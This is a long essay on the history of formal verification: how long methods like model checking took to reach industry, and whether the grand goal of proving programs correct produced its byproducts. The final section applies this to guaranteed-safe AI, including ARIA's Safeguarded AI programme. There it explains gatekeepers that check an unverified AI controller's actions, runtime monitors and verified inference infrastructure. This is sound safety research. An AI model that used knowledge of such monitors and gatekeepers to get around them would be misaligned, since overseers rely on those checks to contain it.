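The no-crash theorems largely avoided this problem, because "does not crash" means the same thing for every program, and volunteers and companies had already written the fuzz tests. The Signal proof, by contrast, depends on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of machine code, three times the length of seL4's C code.

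Chaudhuri and colleagues checked the specifications for errors by running their system on older versions of Signal with known flaws. The system found the flaws and could not complete the proofs. A specification that was too weak would have allowed some of the flaws, so this test is useful, but only for the kinds of mistake that somebody has already made.

Tolmach and Klaus conclude that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. Keles is optimistic about the technology in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified". Someone who hears that both cJSON and seL4 have proofs could easily think they have the same guarantee.

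### Failed or late?

The first premise of the argument from precedent is that the attempt to make full correctness proofs routine for ordinary software failed for decades. That description still fits some of the attempt's five demands better than others.

| Demand | seL4 | 123 libraries | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete specification | Mostly, but without timing | No | No, selected security properties |
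| All inputs | Yes | Under 64 MB | Yes, within the model |
| Real code | Yes, down to the binary on some processors | Yes, but for a processor few users have | Yes, in a test program |
| Any program | No, designed for proof | Existing programs with one thread | One existing program |
| Affordable effort | About 20 person-years | A few weeks | Four weeks |

The two figures in weeks are calendar time, and many AI agents can work at once, so these figures are not directly comparable with person-years. Still, specialists could not have come close to doing this work by hand. At the seL4 team's pace of 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. People would have written shorter proofs, but not thousands of times shorter.

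The premise that formal methods fell short of their ambitions therefore still holds for the past. Hoare's rules were 57 years old when Claude verified the libraries, and ordinary programmers had not made proof part of their work in that time. But as regards the effort proofs take and, to a large extent, their use on existing code, the ambition now looks delayed rather than impossible. Anyone who cites formal methods as a programme that missed its goal but produced useful results anyway should add that the miss may have been temporary.

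The byproducts also helped end the delay. Claude and AlphaProof Code relied on Rocq and Lean to reject bad proofs, and on decades of work on describing processors in logic. Language models, which had been the missing part, came from outside the field, and nobody planning research on program proof in 1970 or even 2010 could have counted on them.

There is no comparable sign that the goal of complete specifications is only delayed. The proofs of autumn 2026 used existing tests, published standards or a limited set of properties that experts could state, and most ordinary software has no written definition of what it should do.

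## How long the payoffs took to reach industry

Claude's proofs about open-source libraries came 59 years after Floyd showed how to prove a program correct. Most of the byproducts also took decades to reach industry, which matters because AI safety research may not have that long. A time lag here is the number of years from an idea's first publication to its routine industrial use.

### Nine lags

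| Case | First publication | First working tool | First routine industrial use | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation logic | 2001 | Smallfoot, 2005 | Infer at Facebook, 2014 | 13 |
| TLA+ | 1994 | TLC, 1999 | Amazon, 2011 | 17 |
| Model checking | 1982 | EMC, 1983 | Intel's Pentium 4, 2000 | 18 |
| Abstract interpretation | 1977 | Deutsch's analyzer, about 1996 | Astrée at Airbus, 2003 | 26 |
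| Polymorphic types | 1972 | ML, by 1978 | Java generics, 2004 | 32 |
| Symbolic execution | 1976 | Effigy, 1976 | SAGE for Windows 7, 2009 | 33 |
| Ownership types | 1987 | Cyclone, 2002 | Rust in Android, 2022 | 35 |
| Program proof to seL4 | 1967 | King's verifier, 1969 | seL4, 2009 | 42 |
| LCF to Lean | 1972 | LCF, 1972 | Cedar at Amazon, 2024 | 52 |

The median lag is 32 years, and the range is 13 to 52. These figures are less exact than they look, because they depend on judgments about when an idea began and when its use became routine. *Formal Methods From Academia to Practice* (Huisman, Gurov and Malkis) dates Amazon's first use of TLA+ to 2011, but Lamport had described the underlying logic in a 1990 report, four years before the journal article that the table counts from. The 1987 paper behind ownership types was about logic rather than computer memory, and counting from Cyclone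 instead cuts that lag from 35 years to 20. The LCF lag changes most with the starting point, from 52 years if counted from Milner's first system to 9 if counted from the first paper on Lean.

The end dates are just as debatable. The seL4 row arguably ends too early, because it ends with a finished proof rather than routine use. If it ended when Firefox adopted verified cryptography in 2017, the lag would be 50 years. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* points out that companies have less reason than researchers to publicise their use of formal methods, so other rows may end too late.

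*Verification and Formal Methods* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009) describes an early use of program proof that most accounts leave out. Since 1989 a computerised signalling system has controlled the speed of every train on line A of the RER, the Paris commuter railway. Its developers formally specified and verified the safety-critical 63 percent of its 21,000 lines of code. If that counts as routine use, program proof took 22 years to reach industry.

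The next table shows how much these choices matter. Its "earlier uses" are the Paris railway, the sale of Polyspace from 1999, and Intel's use of HOL Light for the Itanium, which went on sale in 2001.

| How to count | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| First publication to routine use, as above | 32 | 13–52 |
| First working tool to routine use | 20 | 7–52 |
| First publication, with the three earlier uses | 22 | 13–35 |
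| First working tool, with the three earlier uses | 20 | 3–33 |

Two to three decades is therefore a fair summary only for ideas that succeeded. Capability hardware, which the PSOS team began designing in 1973, was still missing from ordinary phones and laptops in 2025, and an abandoned idea has no end date. The medians don't measure how likely a new idea is to reach industry.

### Redwine and Riddle's estimate

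Samuel Redwine and William Riddle's *Software Technology Maturation* (1985) studied how long new software technologies took to spread. *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1999) reports their main finding, that a technology needed 15 to 20 years to mature enough to be popularised. The fastest took 11 years, the slowest 23, and the mean was 17. Once developed, a technology took 7.5 years on average to become widely available.

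Formal methods look slow by comparison. Six of the nine lags are longer than Redwine and Riddle's slowest case, and the median of 20 years from first working tool to routine use is well over twice their 7.5 years. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since many of the first tools in the table were research prototypes that no company could have used.

Their sample was also mixed. Pfleeger complains that they defined "technology" loosely, and their cases ranged from the Unix operating system to an Air Force regulation, which an organisation can impose by order. One case was formal verification. According to Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, they placed it in the fifth of six phases, in which people outside the original group use and extend a technology before it becomes popular. Only six of their fourteen technologies had reached the last phase,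 so their averages probably favour technologies that matured quickly. They warned that they had too few cases to establish a normal timeline, and that one technology's history was a poor basis for predicting another's.

They measured popularity by whether a technology had spread to 40 and then 70 percent of its community. Property checking, one of the most successful byproducts, was used in 35 percent of chip designs in 2022, forty years after the first paper on model checking. That figure is a share of designs, not engineers, but it suggests that "routine use" at one large company can come long before general use.

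### What adoption surveys found

Woodcock and colleagues surveyed 54 industrial projects that had used formal methods. The share using model checking rose from 3 of 21 projects in the 1990s to 16 of 27 in the following decade. The share using proof fell from 33 to 22 percent, which could be chance. Respondents reported better quality in 92 percent of projects, but only 10 percent could say anything about the effect on cost. The researchers chose projects they already knew about, so the survey shows which methods users preferred but not how many companies used formal methods.

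In *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020), 64 percent of 130 specialists called the impact of formal methods on industrial software development a partial success, and only 3 percent called it a success. About two thirds thought the methods were ready for extensive industrial use "only to a limited extent". One respondent said that successful tools usually get a new name, which makes adoption look lower than it is. For example, few programmers who use a type checker would say they use formal methods.

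Later accounts differ on how far adoption has gone. SRI International (2025), which sells such work, described the verification of microprocessors, separation kernels and cryptographic libraries as "almost routine". *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) collected successes from railways to chip-making machines but found that most software projects lacked the discipline of other engineering fields. Chiari (2025) described industrial use as siloed, with few success stories. These accounts are compatible because a method can be routine in a few industries and almost unknown in the rest.

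### The verdict of 2002

In June 2002 Richard Clayton, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, reviewed Donald MacKenzie's history of the field, *Mechanizing Proof*, for Times Higher Education. His review, *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, concluded that 50 years of work had "failed to create anything of significant practical use". Clayton cited the exponential growth in the complexity of program proofs, the covert channels that nobody could eliminate, and the cost and delay of verified systems.

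Those reasons were sound, and people using ordinary computers in 2002 would have noticed little benefit. But the conclusion was already too strong, because verified software had been controlling Paris trains for 13 years and Intel had made formal verification part of the Pentium 4's development.

The timing was even more misleading, because only one of the nine cases, model checking, had reached routine use by the date in the first table. Abstract interpretation followed in 2003 and polymorphic types in 2004, and the other six took 7 to 22 years more. By mid-2002, work on Astrée and SLAM was well under way, but neither was yet a routine industrial tool.

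When research takes this long to reach industry, interim assessments will tend to undercount its benefits, but supporters of a programme that will never produce any can make the same argument. An observer in 2002 would have needed intermediate evidence to tell the two cases apart, such as whether tools were handling larger programs each year and whether anyone outside universities was paying for them. Both were true of static analysis and model checking, but not of the secure operating systems Clayton had in mind, for which neither was true.

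### Five causes of delay

*Limited computing power* held back methods that search or calculate over huge numbers of cases. Hoare (2009) estimated in *Retrospective* that since 1969 computers had improved about a thousandfold in each of capacity, speed and cost, and proof algorithms at least a thousandfold as well. Multiplying the four factors gives a trillion. Hoare called this crude, and it overstates the gain, because a thousand times more memory does not make a solver a thousand times faster. Hardware does not explain every lag, either. ML inferred polymorphic types on the computers of the 1970s, yet Java did not get generics until 2004.

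Solver progress contributed separately. Decision diagrams raised the number of states that tools could handle from about a million to more than 10²⁰. Matching that with hardware alone would take a 10¹⁴-fold improvement, or about 93 years if speed doubled every two years. Better automation also reduced the work of proving programs correct, as Woodcock and colleagues show with two Paris rail projects.

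| | Métro Line 14 | Roissy airport shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of program code | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proofs | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share needing human help | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Person-months of that help | 7.1 | 4.6 |

*Missing tools* were a problem even when the method worked. In the 2020 survey, 67 percent of the experts blamed academic tools that were limited and not professionally maintained. Researchers earn promotion by publishing new results, not by fixing installers or answering users' questions. The experts split almost evenly on whether universities or companies should build usable tools, which may help explain why often neither did. SLAM became a product only after Microsoft gave it a separate development team.

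Seventy-two percent of these experts chose training as an obstacle, more than chose any other. The *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, which covered 31 people at nine aerospace organisations, also ranked education among the top three barriers. But specialists who teach formal methods may be quick to blame a lack of training. Amazon's first users learned TLA+ in two to three weeks, so a lack of training cannot account for much of a 17-year lag there. It is a more convincing explanation for the slow spread of full proofs, which demand much more skill.

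The last cause was the lack of *a buyer with an expensive failure*. Hoare had expected fatal accidents and lawsuits to persuade managers to try verification, but he wrote that "This never happened." Managers responded to the 1996 Ariane 5 failure with more testing. Hoare's account is incomplete, because the failure also led to the analyzer that became Polyspace, but it explains why one disaster did not change the whole industry. Most of the cost of software errors fell on users, in small amounts, instead of on the companies that could have prevented them. Hoare credits hackers with finally creating demand for verification, since they exploit flaws that no reasonable testing would find.

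The history of floating-point hardware shows how much a company's own losses affect when it adopts formal methods. In 1986 the chip maker Inmos began developing the T800 processor, and each month of delay would cost an estimated $1 million. According to Woodcock and colleagues, a formal development of its floating-point unit finished at least three months ahead of a parallel conventional one. Users found only two bugs in the resulting internal code, both introduced after the verified stage. Formal methods had worked on a commercial chip years before Intel's division bug, but Intel made proof of arithmetic a focus only after that bug had cost it money.

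Governments could also create demand by requiring formal methods. Pfleeger notes that Britain's Ministry of Defence did so for safety-critical systems when there was little evidence that the methods helped. Later versions of the ministry's standard dropped the explicit requirement.

Some of these methods could not have spread until computers and solvers were powerful enough. But whether there was a motivated buyer better explains who adopted them first, and why types and TLA+ took so long even though they didn't need much computing power.

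### Whether AI shortens the lag

Even when AI produces a proof in weeks, organisations still have to adopt the result. The Software Engineering Institute's *A Conceptual Framework for Software Technology Transition* (1993) treats research, product development and adoption within organisations as three separate cycles. A faster prover directly speeds up only research, although AI that writes software can help with product development.

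Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 people who prove programs correct and analysed 29 of the interviews. Most of the interviewees were academics, and many had built the tools they used, but nearly all discussed industrial projects. The table lists some of the obstacles they raised, with a judgement of how far AI proof writing removes each.

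| Obstacle | Interviewees (of 29) | Does AI proof writing remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Need for expertise | 19 | Largely, for writing proofs |
| Explaining results to non-specialists | 15 | Little |
| Constructing the proof | 12 | Largely |
| Keeping proofs up to date | 12 | Probably, if AI can redo them cheaply |
| Unclear requirements | 11 | Little |
| Connecting to unverified code | 8 | Partly |

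The number of people who mentioned an obstacle doesn't measure how many years of delay it causes, but several of the obstacles concern agreement between people. One interviewee said engineering teams had refused to accept automatically generated code into their projects because "No human would write this," a complaint that a proof of correctness would not have answered.

Infer's move into code review at Facebook showed that adoption need not take decades once a tool fits the way people work. AI could make adoption easier. A company whose AI agents write both the code and the proofs does not have to train its programmers in logic. AI that finds flaws cheaply will also lead more companies to suffer the kind of expensive failures that persuaded earlier buyers.

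The proofs of 2026 are too recent to show how much faster adoption will be. If Redwine and Riddle's 7.5-year figure applied to the library proofs that Anthropic announced in October 2026, the technique would become widely available in 2034. Their figure comes from technologies of the 1960s and 1970s, so it is a reference point more than a forecast. The US military has not solved the adoption problem either. *Provable Security* (Shull 2026), a May talk by a Pentagon official responsible for software, described a strategy to bridge the "transition gap" as still in development.

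## Whether the byproducts needed the grand ambition

Type inference, model checking and sound static analysis all appeared after researchers set out to prove software correct, but that doesn't show that the attempt produced them. The argument from precedent depends on the assumption that it did. To test that assumption, we have to ask whether and when the same tools, or others that do the same job, would have appeared if the same researchers, with the same money, had aimed only at modest improvements such as better compilers, tests and languages.

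The dates matter because a tool that would have arrived anyway, ten years later, earns the ambition credit for only ten years of its use:

credit = yearly benefit × (year it would have appeared − year it did appear)

A tool counts as *independent* of the ambition if it would have appeared less than five years later without it, and as *sped up* by the ambition if the delay would have been five to twenty years. It counts as *dependent* if the delay would have been longer or the tool would never have appeared. Nobody can observe when a tool would have appeared without the ambition, but the way it began gives some idea.

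### Tools that grew out of the goal

A tool can be useful if it usually works, but proving it correct requires saying exactly what it guarantees, which takes theory. In the early 1970s compiler writers had algorithms for tracing things like which assignments to a variable could still be in force at a given line. Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2021), in *History of Abstract Interpretation*, point out that nobody had tied these algorithms to a mathematical model of what programs do, which made it hard to design new ones systematically. The Cousots needed such a model to prove their analysis correct. Once they had it, one general proof covered analyses of intervals, odd and even numbers, and null pointers.

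Failed attempts at proof were also productive. Before moving to Stanford in 1970, Milner wrote an automatic theorem prover and tried to verify programs with it, but it was too weak. Gordon (2015), in *Tactics for mechanized reasoning*, credits those failures with inspiring LCF, in which a person guides the proof. LCF in turn needed a programming language, ML. Milner (1982), in *How ML Evolved*, wrote that the task "seemed to determine the language". Polymorphic types, for example, were included so that users would not have to declare a new version of the same list-processing function for every type of list.

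Edmund Clarke's early work had a similar starting point. According to *Edmund Clarke, 1945–2020* (Lipton, 2021), it identified features of programming languages that Hoare's logic handled badly. His later work on model checking was partly a reaction against manual proof. James King described symbolic execution in 1976. Hoare noted that King had proposed a program verifier in his 1969 dissertation.

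A large goal can also attract researchers and funders who are willing to wait for results. Hoare left industry for a university in 1968, expecting the work to fill his career and to find little industrial use until he retired. Both expectations had come true by 1999. Britain's Science Research Council paid for Edinburgh LCF, and Milner and Gordon later won a second grant. Few companies would have funded work on that timescale. In *The Verifying Compiler* (2003), Hoare doubted that industry would build such a compiler, because commercial toolmakers had to stay compatible with old code and habits. *The Challenge of Software Verification* (Shankar, 2005) records that his revival of the goal drew about 50 people to a workshop in April 2004 and more to a second in 2005. But attendance doesn't show that those people would otherwise have done less useful work.

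### Other routes to the same tools

The ambition contributed almost nothing to basic types. The committee that designed Algol 58 adopted the word "type" at a meeting in Zurich as a collective name for classes such as integer and Boolean. Martini (2015), in *Several Types of Types in Programming Languages*, finds no sign that mathematical logic played any part. By 1957 the logician Haskell Curry had developed a theory of typed programs that included a theorem much like Milner's later result that well-typed programs cannot go wrong, but Martini knows of no later language that it influenced.

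Programmer-defined types have a more mixed history. McCarthy, who hoped to replace debugging with proof, proposed general ways of building new types from old ones. Around 1965 Hoare turned part of that proposal into record types, which group several named values. Algol W, a precursor of Pascal, included them. But business languages such as Cobol already had simpler records.

Program analysis also had a second source. In the mid-1970s, compiler researchers developed monotone data flow frameworks, a general theory with the same purpose as abstract interpretation. It covered only analyses certain to finish within a known limit, so it could not handle intervals as the Cousots did. Still, it shows that a general theory would have emerged without the grand ambition. Practical work also helped program proof. In 2003 Hoare noted that optimizing compilers by then contained many of the analyses that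 correctness proofs needed.

Milner's team learned only afterwards that Hindley had already found their method of type inference. Fuzzing, code review and commercial bug finders such as Coverity grew from practical needs. Companies that had sophisticated tools did not always need them. A reader commenting on a blog post by Regehr (2012) recalls that a Microsoft researcher who had run a heavyweight analysis project moved to a product team and found that simple checks were enough. This account is second-hand, but it fits Coverity's experience.

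Plenty of people always pursued modest aims, too. Communications of the ACM's *Technical Perspective* on CompCert says that for 40 years most computer scientists had dismissed the vision of proved programs as unrealistic. This majority built most of the software industry's tools, but it did not build a sound analyzer like Astrée or a verified compiler.

### Hoare on reliability without proof

Hoare himself gave some of the best evidence against the ambition. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, asked why the disasters that researchers had predicted twenty years earlier had not happened. Of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers, only ten or so came from errors in software. Hoare mainly credited ordinary engineering:

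- **Management.** Reviews at every stage exposed mistakes before they became expensive, especially mistakes about what customers needed.
- **Testing.** A failed test revealed weak methods and careless programmers as well as a faulty program.
- **Debugging.** Programmers removed the errors that users actually met.
- **Over-engineering.** Systems carried spare capacity and redundant checks. In some, programs that checked and repaired the system's own tables raised the time between crashes from hours to months.

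Debugging has worked better than expected, given that programs contain far more errors than anyone can fix. Hoare explained this by comparing errors to two kinds of mosquito, one that bites immediately and one that hardly ever bites. Suppose users of a mature system report 100 new errors a year, each of which would not recur for 5,000 years. The system then contains about 500,000 such errors. Fixing 100 a year for a thousand years would remove only a fifth of them, but the rest are rare enough for users to live with.

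Hoare thought proof had played a small direct role but a larger conceptual one. His main example was structured programming, in which programmers use loops and branches instead of jumps from one line to another. They could benefit from it without proving any actual program correct. IBM's managers accepted it after a theorem by Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini showed that programs could always do without jumps. Hoare's kind of logic gave an objective reason to prefer such programs, because proofs about jumps are more complicated.

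The paper is an expert's survey of practice, with few measurements, and Hoare called its distinction between two kinds of error a conjecture. Surfing Complexity's *How did software get so reliable without proof?* objects that he overlooked the human operators who keep such systems running. Because of them, a system can be more reliable than its software. Regehr adds that security had become software's great weakness by 2012. This undermines the mosquito argument, because attackers search for the errors that ordinary users never meet.

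In his 2009 retrospective, Hoare said he had been "spectacularly wrong" in 1969 to expect testing to become less effective as programs grew. He had come to think rigorous testing worked largely by driving error-prone programmers out of the profession, and that his "basic mistake" had been to set proof against testing when each supported the other. After joining Microsoft, he was surprised that programmers used assertions to catch errors in overnight tests rather than to prove anything. He had also expected standard logic to be enough for proofs about programs, but researchers needed new theories such as separation logic.

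Hoare still held to the ideal of correct programs, which he compared to pure materials in chemistry. He argued that academics should pursue it far beyond what industry currently wants, because nobody can foresee which theories industry will need. For example, nobody in 1969 had planned for the demand for verification that hackers later created.

### A grade for each byproduct

The grades below are judgements based on how each tool began.

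| Byproduct | Grade | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic types | Independent | Compilers needed them to lay out memory | High |
| Fuzzing and rule-based bug finders | Independent | They met practical needs with little theory | High |
| Property-based testing | Sped up | Its properties resemble Hoare's conditions, but testers could have invented them | Low |
| Polymorphic type inference | Sped up | LCF needed it, but Hindley already had the method | Medium |
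| Ownership types | Sped up | Logic supplied the theory, but C++ programmers already tracked ownership | Low |
| Model checking | Sped up | Its inventors wanted to avoid manual proof, but chip makers would have needed something similar | Medium |
| Symbolic execution | Sped up | King came to it from program proof, but testers also wanted inputs for rare paths | Medium |
| SMT solvers | Sped up | Program verifiers needed them early, but chip designers also wanted better solvers | Medium |
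| Proof assistants | Sped up | LCF's design spread furthest, but Automath had begun separately in 1967 to check mathematics | Medium |
| TLA+ and Alloy | Sped up | Both drew on formal specification, but engineers would have wanted to simulate designs anyway | Low |
| Sound static analyzers | Dependent | Compiler writers did not need to prove that errors were absent | Medium |
| Infer | Dependent | Separation logic extends Hoare's logic | High |
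| Verified kernels and compilers | Dependent | The full proof is the product | High |

The byproducts with the most users, such as basic types, needed the grand ambition least. Those that depended on it serve narrower purposes, though an error in a flight-control program can do great harm. The byproducts therefore still help justify the attempt, but less strongly, because most of the tools would have come without it, only later.

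Even that may give the ambition too much credit. An idea published ten years earlier doesn't necessarily reach industry ten years earlier. Symbolic execution wasn't practical until solvers improved and computers got faster. If King had published in 1990 instead of 1976, Microsoft might still have built SAGE at about the same time.

### Survivors and forgotten projects

The table lists only tools that succeeded. Suppose 100 ambitious research programmes miss their goals, and ten of them leave something valuable behind. A historian who starts from valuable tools and traces them back will find only those ten, and may conclude that ambitious failures usually produce something valuable. Formal methods can show that a failed programme may leave valuable tools behind, but one field is very little evidence of how often this happens.

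In a 2003 paper, Hoare required any grand challenge to bring some benefit "even if the project as a whole fails". He also listed past challenges that had failed, including a cure for cancer within ten years and automatic translation from Russian to English. In 1996 he had credited the cancer campaign with contributing to molecular medicine, but he did not check what each of the other failures had left behind.

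Survival can also depend on luck. Paulson recalls that nobody cared about Cambridge LCF, the version he helped to build, because researchers had lost interest in the theory behind its logic. Its code survived because it ran ML fast enough to be useful to the builders of HOL and other proof assistants, whereas nobody picked up Curry's typed programs in this way. If those builders had started from scratch, LCF might now look like a dead end.

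A further problem is that much of this history comes from the people who made it, and they may assign credit in hindsight. Cousot admits that the Cousots found Peter Naur's earlier work on a similar method only after they had developed their own, and then cited it in their 1976 paper. When Naur, who chaired their conference session, thanked them for building so beautifully on his work, they did not dare tell him that they had added the citation afterwards. Hoare, by contrast, may claim too much for theory in his 1996 paper. He counts type checking as a "triumph of theory", whereas Martini's documents suggest that the first types in programming came from compiler design.

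### What else the researchers could have done

A fair estimate of the byproducts' value subtracts the value of what the proof researchers could have done instead. They could have worked on fuzzing, which needed no new theory and ran on ordinary computers. Miller began it only in the late 1980s, and a few verification researchers might have started it ten years earlier. Proof researchers could also have carefully studied which practices prevent errors. In 1996 Hoare suggested tracing a sample of errors to their causes and testing proposed remedies on existing code. He knew of a business that had spent many millions on a change without any such trial.

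Pursuing proof probably cost little money. Hoare thought a grand challenge might take a thousand person-years, and cited an estimate that unreliable software cost the United States $60 billion a year. At $200,000 per person-year, the whole project would cost $200 million, which equals about 29 hours of those losses. But Hoare also said skill and originality were scarcer than money. The project's demand on the attention of people like Milner and the Cousots mattered more, and nobody knows what they would have produced with a more modest goal.

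### Evidence that could settle it

Grant proposals would help show whether funders paid for the ambition or for the tools. The Science Research Council's files on LCF and the French contract that supported the Cousots in 1975 are obvious places to start. If reviewers approved LCF mainly because it might lead to proved programs, the case that the ambition was necessary would be stronger. But applicants may have promised more than they believed. Hoare wrote in 1996 that false predictions were by then needed "just to maintain a declining flow of funds for research".

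Private notes and early drafts are better evidence of what researchers were thinking. In handwritten notes from 1974, Radhia Cousot worked out intervals for a small loop, which supports Patrick Cousot's account of how the method began. But Giacobazzi and Ranzato report that in 1972, before the summer school on program proof, both Cousots were using static analysis in their work on parsers, the parts of compilers that read a program's text. Abstract interpretation therefore also had a practical origin, which is one reason for only medium confidence that it depended on the grand ambition.

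Citation trails are useful mainly when historians can compare versions of a paper. If a reference first appears in the final version, as Naur's may have, the writer probably discovered the cited work after the earlier version. High citation counts are less informative, and Cousot suspects that most authors who cite the famous 1977 paper have not read it.

Independent discovery is the most informative evidence when the second group did not share the ambition. Queille and Sifakis discovered model checking independently, so the field did not need Clarke and Emerson in particular. But both teams wanted to verify concurrent systems, so this doesn't show that model checking would have appeared without that aim. Data flow frameworks are a better test because their inventors wanted faster programs and still reached part of the Cousots' theory at about the same time.

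## What the record implies for guaranteed-safe AI research

Safeguarded AI, a well-funded programme on guaranteed-safe AI, has already dropped part of its original goal and turned to byproducts. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which pays for ambitious long-term research, launched the programme in 2024.

### ARIA's change of course

According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped the demonstration would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. A gatekeeper is a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and lets it through only if it meets a safety specification.

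ARIA had also planned to fund machine-learning research on the skills this would take, such as building models and proofs, but it stopped that part in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said every leading model of the past year had been more capable than expected. He said many of the necessary skills would therefore probably arrive without ARIA's help, and the programme would more likely than not have turned down every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million to its tools for modelling and proof.

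ARIA later cancelled a second call, for applications that control physical systems. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that AI progress had disproved "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can run an equally dangerous model without one. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that countries have become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time.

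The £59 million programme now aims to produce an open-source toolkit that many AI agents can use to write verified software and models. Its wider purpose is to help essential systems withstand attacks and accidents involving AI. Cybersecurity comes first, partly because Dalrymple expected quicker results there. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which once communicated over dedicated wires and now use the internet. The precedent was HACMS, the DARPA programme behind the hack-resistant helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led it, now runs ARIA.

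None of this shows that guaranteed-safe AI is technically impossible. ARIA changed course because AI improved faster than it had assumed and political agreement looked less likely. Changing circumstances also helped to end work on Digital's VAX security kernel, which was never released. ARIA, however, makes the tools it funds open source or freely licensed by default, so they could outlast the programme, which ends in late 2027. Ammann lists their maintenance after that date as an open question.

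### A gatekeeper for a train

A gatekeeper can sometimes control an AI without analyzing how the AI works. In an earlier post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann describes a design with two controllers. A capable but unverified AI normally runs the system, and a simple backup is ready to take over. The gatekeeper checks only that the backup could still recover if the AI kept control a little longer.

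Suppose a train is 100 metres from the end of its track and moving at 20 metres per second. The AI can speed it up by at most 2 metres per second each second. The backup can slow it by 4 metres per second each second, so it needs v²/8 metres to stop the train from speed v. Every second, the gatekeeper calculates whether the backup could still stop the train in time if the AI first accelerated as hard as it can.

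| Time | Distance left | Speed | After one more second of full acceleration | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100 m | 20 m/s | 79 m left, 60.5 m needed to stop | The AI keeps control |
| 1 s | 79 m | 22 m/s | 56 m left, 72 m needed to stop | The backup brakes |

The train stops with 18.5 metres to spare. One loop invariant is that the brakes can still stop the train, and it holds whatever happens inside the AI.

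It also depends on the assumed braking rate. If wet rails cut that rate to 3 metres per second each second, stopping from 22 metres per second takes 80.7 metres, and the train hits the end. Ammann's remedy is sound over-approximation, which covers every possible behaviour of the physical system, just as Astrée's intervals cover every possible value of a program's variables. A gatekeeper that allowed for wet rails would brake at the start, and the train would stop safely on wet or dry rails. On dry days it would stop the AI sooner than necessary, the equivalent of a false alarm.

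### What the research might leave behind

Work on guaranteed-safe AI has at least five candidate byproducts, each of which resembles an earlier tool.

| Candidate | Status in 2026 | Nearest historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Specification languages | ARIA-funded teams are developing a common basis for many kinds of model | TLA+ and Alloy |
| Learned certificates for controllers | Research methods exist, and ARIA wants shared infrastructure for them | The ellipses Astrée uses for digital filters |
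| Neural network verifiers | They prove local properties of networks far smaller than leading language models | Astrée's intervals and octagons |
| Runtime monitors | Engineers already use them widely | AWS's PObserve, which compares a running system with its model |
| Verified software | AI systems have proved selected properties of real programs | seL4 and CompCert |

A learned certificate is a mathematical function that shows a controller is safe. AI searches for the function, and a much simpler program checks it. Suppose a robot is n steps from a cliff. At each move it goes one step away from the cliff with probability 2/3 and one step towards it with probability 1/3. Let V(n) = (1/2)ⁿ, which equals 1 at the cliff's edge. After one move, the average value of V is

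2/3 × (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹ + 1/3 × (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1/2)ⁿ

so V does not rise on average. A standard theorem then says that the chance of ever reaching the cliff is no greater than V's starting value. From ten steps away, that is 1/1,024, or about 0.1 percent, however long the robot keeps moving. A person can find V for this robot. For a neural network that steers a machine with dozens of moving parts, researchers train a second network to serve as V. Floyd's decreasing quantity, which shows that a program finishes, is an ancestor of the idea.

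Specification languages are the least certain candidate. Ammann wants a common foundation for models that mix software, physics, chance and neural networks, and compares this to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis for the database language SQL. Jackson and Wing advised the opposite in 1996, saying that a language should leave out whatever tools could not analyse. TLA+ and Alloy succeeded with small models of selected risks, so history supports a modest language more than a universal one. AI assistants might make a universal language more practical by handling complexity that human users could not.

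Monitors can be useful even when the proof behind a system is incomplete, because they detect when reality departs from the model and can hand control to a backup. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced a Gödel-style proof that it says supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. But a monitor helps only if there is time to react and a safe state to return to, as when a train can brake. Once a file has been stolen, switching to a backup can't undo the theft.

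Verified software is the most mature of the five. The work on 123 libraries that Anthropic described did not depend on a complete theory of safe AI. ARIA is now funding Keystone, a project by Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. Donaldson (2026) explains in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that this software is a good target because a language model's next word is an exactly defined function of its weights and the preceding text. The specification is therefore clear even though the optimised code is complicated. Donaldson, who leads the project with colleagues, also wants to rule out leaks between customers who share a processor. A successful proof would show that the server runs the model faithfully, but it would not stop the model from giving dangerous advice.

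Some security specialists already want such components. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, from the US research institute RAND, proposes formally verified protocols for data centres that could protect AI models from the most capable governments. RAND also published an expert survey in June 2026, which Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes as examining whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. This question is narrower than whether anyone can prove an AI system safe, and a positive answer would support the fallback benefit without making the main goal any more likely.

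### How much a partial guarantee is worth

Dalrymple and colleagues see no sharp line between success and failure, and their definition accepts guarantees of several strengths. The strongest is a proof that the system always meets its specification. A weaker one is a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation. The weakest is an estimate of that limit that is certain to become correct only with unlimited computing time. Ammann concedes that nobody can fully trust such an estimate at any given moment, because the calculation may not yet have covered every way the system could fail.

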